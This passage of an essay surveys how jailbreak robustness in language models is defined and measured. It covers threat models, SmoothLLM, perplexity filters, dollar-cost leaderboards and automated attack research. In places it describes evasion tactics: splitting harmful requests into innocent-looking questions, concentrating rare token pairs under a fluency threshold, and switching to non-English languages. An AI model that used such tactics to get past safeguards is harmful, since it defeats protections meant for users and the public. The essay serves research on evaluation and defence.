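Not every area has all these difficulties. Success is fairly clear in prompt-injection tests that check an agent's actions, even though the attacker can write any text. In machine unlearning, the goal has become vague. Researchers originally wanted to make a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular record, and exact methods for this exist. With language models, they may want to remove everything a model knows about a topic such as Harry Potter. Reviews and encyclopaedia articles also describe the plot, so nobody can say exactly which records the model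 should forget.

### The case for smaller problems

Rando and colleagues accept two goals for research on attacks and want researchers to state which one each paper serves. The first is to find vulnerabilities in real systems, where a demonstration can be valuable even if nobody can define the harm precisely, provided the danger is clear and immediate. The second is to understand attacks and defences scientifically, for which they recommend formal sub-problems like the ℓp limits for images. Under this proposal, a paper claiming a better defence would need a reusable metric, but a paper showing that a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice would not.

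Schwinn and colleagues had made a similar recommendation in 2025, that researchers divide the problem into simpler parts with measurable results and use open models so that others can repeat the experiments. They blame the previous decade's slow progress on badly chosen goals. Researchers focused on improving their scores and neglected rigorous, standardised evaluation, which led them to improvised defences that seemed effective until others tested them properly. Schwinn and colleagues think that work on language models could repeat this pattern, with worse consequences outside the laboratory.

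The history of image defences only partly supports the case for formal limits. Most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 had a precise perturbation budget, yet their developers had greatly overestimated them. The budget did make the errors easy to prove, because anyone can check that an altered image stays within 8/255 and gets the wrong label. Someone who disputes a jailbreak defence may also have to defend the choice of judge, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language-model judges do not reliably measure robustness.

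Some of the improvements that Schwinn and colleagues want don't require limiting what attackers can write. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox that Schwinn co-wrote, corrects bugs in existing attack programs, including errors in how they format a conversation for the model. These corrections alone raised measured attack success by up to 28%. A companion package provides tested versions of 13 judges from earlier papers. Two teams can use the same code and judge and still let attackers write anything.

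### Is the open-ended problem the right one?

Many researchers would object that ℓp limits were always a substitute for the real problem. Researchers could have set similar limits for language models, such as allowing an attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose not to because real attackers face no such restriction. On this view, the problems seem harder only because researchers have stopped simplifying them. The earlier critique by Gilmer and colleagues supports this view, since they found no real attacker who had to follow the standard rules for images.

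SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, shows how a solution to a narrow problem can fail outside it. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its analysis assumes that the attack depends on a short added text, which stops working once enough of its characters change. If the changes to each copy independently disable the attack with probability 0.8, the attack fails on a majority of nine copies about 98% of the time, but voting gives no protection against an attack that the changes never disable.

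*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests SmoothLLM and other defences against semantic attacks, which work through the meaning of a prompt. Changing a few characters leaves the meaning intact, so α is close to zero. With SmoothLLM, the attack success rate hardly changed on four of six models and rose from 24% to 38% on Phi-4. It fell only on Granite, from 56% to 49%, which could be due to chance. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than on the same model with no defence.

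Rando and colleagues reply that researchers who cannot solve carefully limited problems have little hope of solving broader ones. This is a good reason to study small problems only if their solutions help with the larger one, and SmoothLLM's solution to one such problem did not help against semantic attacks. But SmoothLLM stated its assumption, so the researchers who tested it could identify why it failed, which might not have been possible for a defence with no stated assumption.

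Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because an image classifier has to recognise cats while never calling anything else a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Some researchers hope to detect those outputs from patterns in the model's internal activity. Rando and colleagues answer that a harmful request can be split into questions that each look innocent, so avoiding harmful outputs in every context is hard to define or test. They also note that similar detectors for adversarial images failed against later attacks.

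### Layered safeguards and newer models

Companies can also protect a model with several layers, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its use. Even if the model doesn't resist every attack, making misuse slow and expensive may be enough, especially if the delay gives governments and other defenders time to prepare.

There is good evidence that safeguards can make attacks harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke one system's safeguards in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the other's took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

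This forty-fold difference does not show that newer models in general are forty times harder to break, because AISI found large differences between recent systems and much weaker protection for most kinds of request outside biology. Some of the change may reflect which systems and requests the institute compared. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them.

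Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but they distinguish this from resisting the best attack. If a company cuts the success rate of a typical attempt from 10% to 1%, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average instead of ten. That could stop a casual user but would hardly slow an automated attack. AISI had found an attack that worked across many harmful requests for every system it had tested.

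They also worry that layered systems are hard for outsiders to study. A company can change a filter without announcing it, and researchers may not know which layer stopped an attack. Secrecy can protect users for a while, as the secret key in Gmail's file classifier did, but it also prevents the kind of independent testing that exposed weak image defences.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes a more practical position. It describes lowering attack success rates as the main challenge and calls for better attacks, more adversarial training and new algorithms. It also concedes that open-ended testing by human attackers depends on their skill and often lacks rigour. The diagnosis by Schwinn and colleagues suggests caution about aiming for lower success rates, because a drop may reflect a stricter judge or a weaker attack.

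### A fluency limit built on a trillion tokens

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) proposes allowing only prompts that look sufficiently like ordinary text. This limit does not depend on an original prompt, and it would exclude the strings of apparent nonsense that some automated attacks produce.

They measure ordinariness with an N-gram model, which is a table of how often short sequences of tokens occur. They built theirs from a trillion tokens of text. For pairs of tokens, the model estimates the probability of a token w from the one before it, and perplexity summarises how surprising a passage of n such pairs is:

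$$p(w_i\mid w_{i-1})\approx\frac{\text{count}(w_{i-1}w_i)}{\text{count}(w_{i-1})} \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(w_i\mid w_{i-1})\Big)^{-1/n}$$

Suppose four successive pairs have probabilities of 1/10, 1/20, 1/5 and 1/10. Their product is 1/10,000, so the perplexity is 10. If the attacker replaces the third pair with one whose probability is one in five million, the perplexity rises to about 316. A prompt is within the threat model if its perplexity is below a fixed threshold. Pairs that never occur in the collected text need a small non-zero probability, since a single zero would make the perplexity infinite.

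The table of counts gives the same estimate of how natural a prompt is whatever model is under attack, whereas a language model's estimate would depend on which model the researchers chose. Researchers can also use the table to look up which pair made a prompt unusual and where that pair normally occurs.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted popular attacks to stay within the fluency limit and compared them. Success rates against modern models with safety training were lower than earlier papers had reported. Attacks that search directly for effective tokens, such as GCG, still did considerably better than those in which another language model writes the prompt. This is surprising because GCG is known for producing gibberish, and a fluency limit should favour prompts written by a language model. A filter that stops the original version of an attack may therefore be much less effective against one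 adapted to it.

The successful attacks relied on rare pairs of tokens. Some pairs never occurred in the collected text, and others were typical of particular sources, such as computer code. An attacker can evidently use a few unusual pairs without exceeding the threshold for the whole prompt, much as an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate a change in a few pixels.

A real attacker has no reason to respect the limit unless the target system enforces it. A company could enforce it by rejecting any prompt above the threshold, which takes little computation. The threat model would then describe a real obstacle, unlike 8/255, which no camera or website imposes. But the limit also rejects non-English text, so a company with customers around the world could not use it unchanged. If the company exempts those languages, an attacker can write in one of them.

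Fluent attacks are a bigger problem. Role-play and template prompts were the most effective category in the MLCommons benchmark, and people can write them in ordinary English. Robustness within the fluency limit would be valuable because it would have to cover these prompts. However, a low success rate for the few automated attacks that Boreiko and colleagues adapted does not establish such robustness, because human attackers may find fluent prompts that those attacks miss. The limit is more useful for comparing automated attacks than for estimating the risk to a chatbot.

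An earlier version of the work, *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, also limited the total computation an attacker could use. A computing budget is more clearly relevant to real attackers, since everyone has to pay for computation.

### Budgets in dollars

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker using its automated toolkit would have to spend to find a reusable jailbreak. An attack counts only if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. In July 2026, an attack that worked in every area tested cost $58 to find for Grok 4.5, and jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

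The $58 attack shows that someone with the toolkit can break Grok 4.5 for that price, and a cheaper attack may exist. The $14,000 estimate does not cover attacks that the toolkit cannot generate. FAR.AI describes the results as "not a certificate of safety". It assumes an attacker who makes little effort, and found that expertise multiplied the number of working attacks about tenfold for some models.

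The price still puts different attacks on one scale without restricting the text. It also supports part of the case for layered safeguards, because FAR.AI credits the two strongest results to more than a year of investment in such safeguards. The price is less stable as a scientific measure, since better tools or cheaper computation can lower it even if the model has not changed.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed another measure for real systems. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, its draft framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four questions: how much capability the attacker gains, how many kinds of misuse it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Capability gain matters most, and it is measured against what attackers can already get elsewhere.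 The same jailbreak could therefore score 2 for capability gain today and 0 in two years if other tools catch up. This scoring suits a company deciding what to repair first, but it would be a poor record of whether defences have improved.

*Claudini* (2026) used fixed tasks of the kind that Schwinn and colleagues recommend. It gave AI agents a library of more than 30 earlier attack methods, a scoring program and a fixed computing budget. In prompt-injection tests against a model trained to resist them, the agents' methods succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. This weakens the claim that strong attacks need human ingenuity, although the study compared the agents' methods with other programs, not with expert attackers. The study also shows a practical advantage of narrow problems, because an agent can improve an attack by trial and error only if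 something scores each attempt.

Anthropic used a similar arrangement for defences in August 2026. Its automated researchers tried to correct one fault at a time in small open models, such as one with two billion parameters. For each fault, they tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and separate benchmarks tested whether the improvement carried over. The jailbreak benchmark combines three kinds of attack so that a fix for only one would not be enough. People can write many more kinds of attack than these, and a fix that works on a small model may fail on a much larger one.
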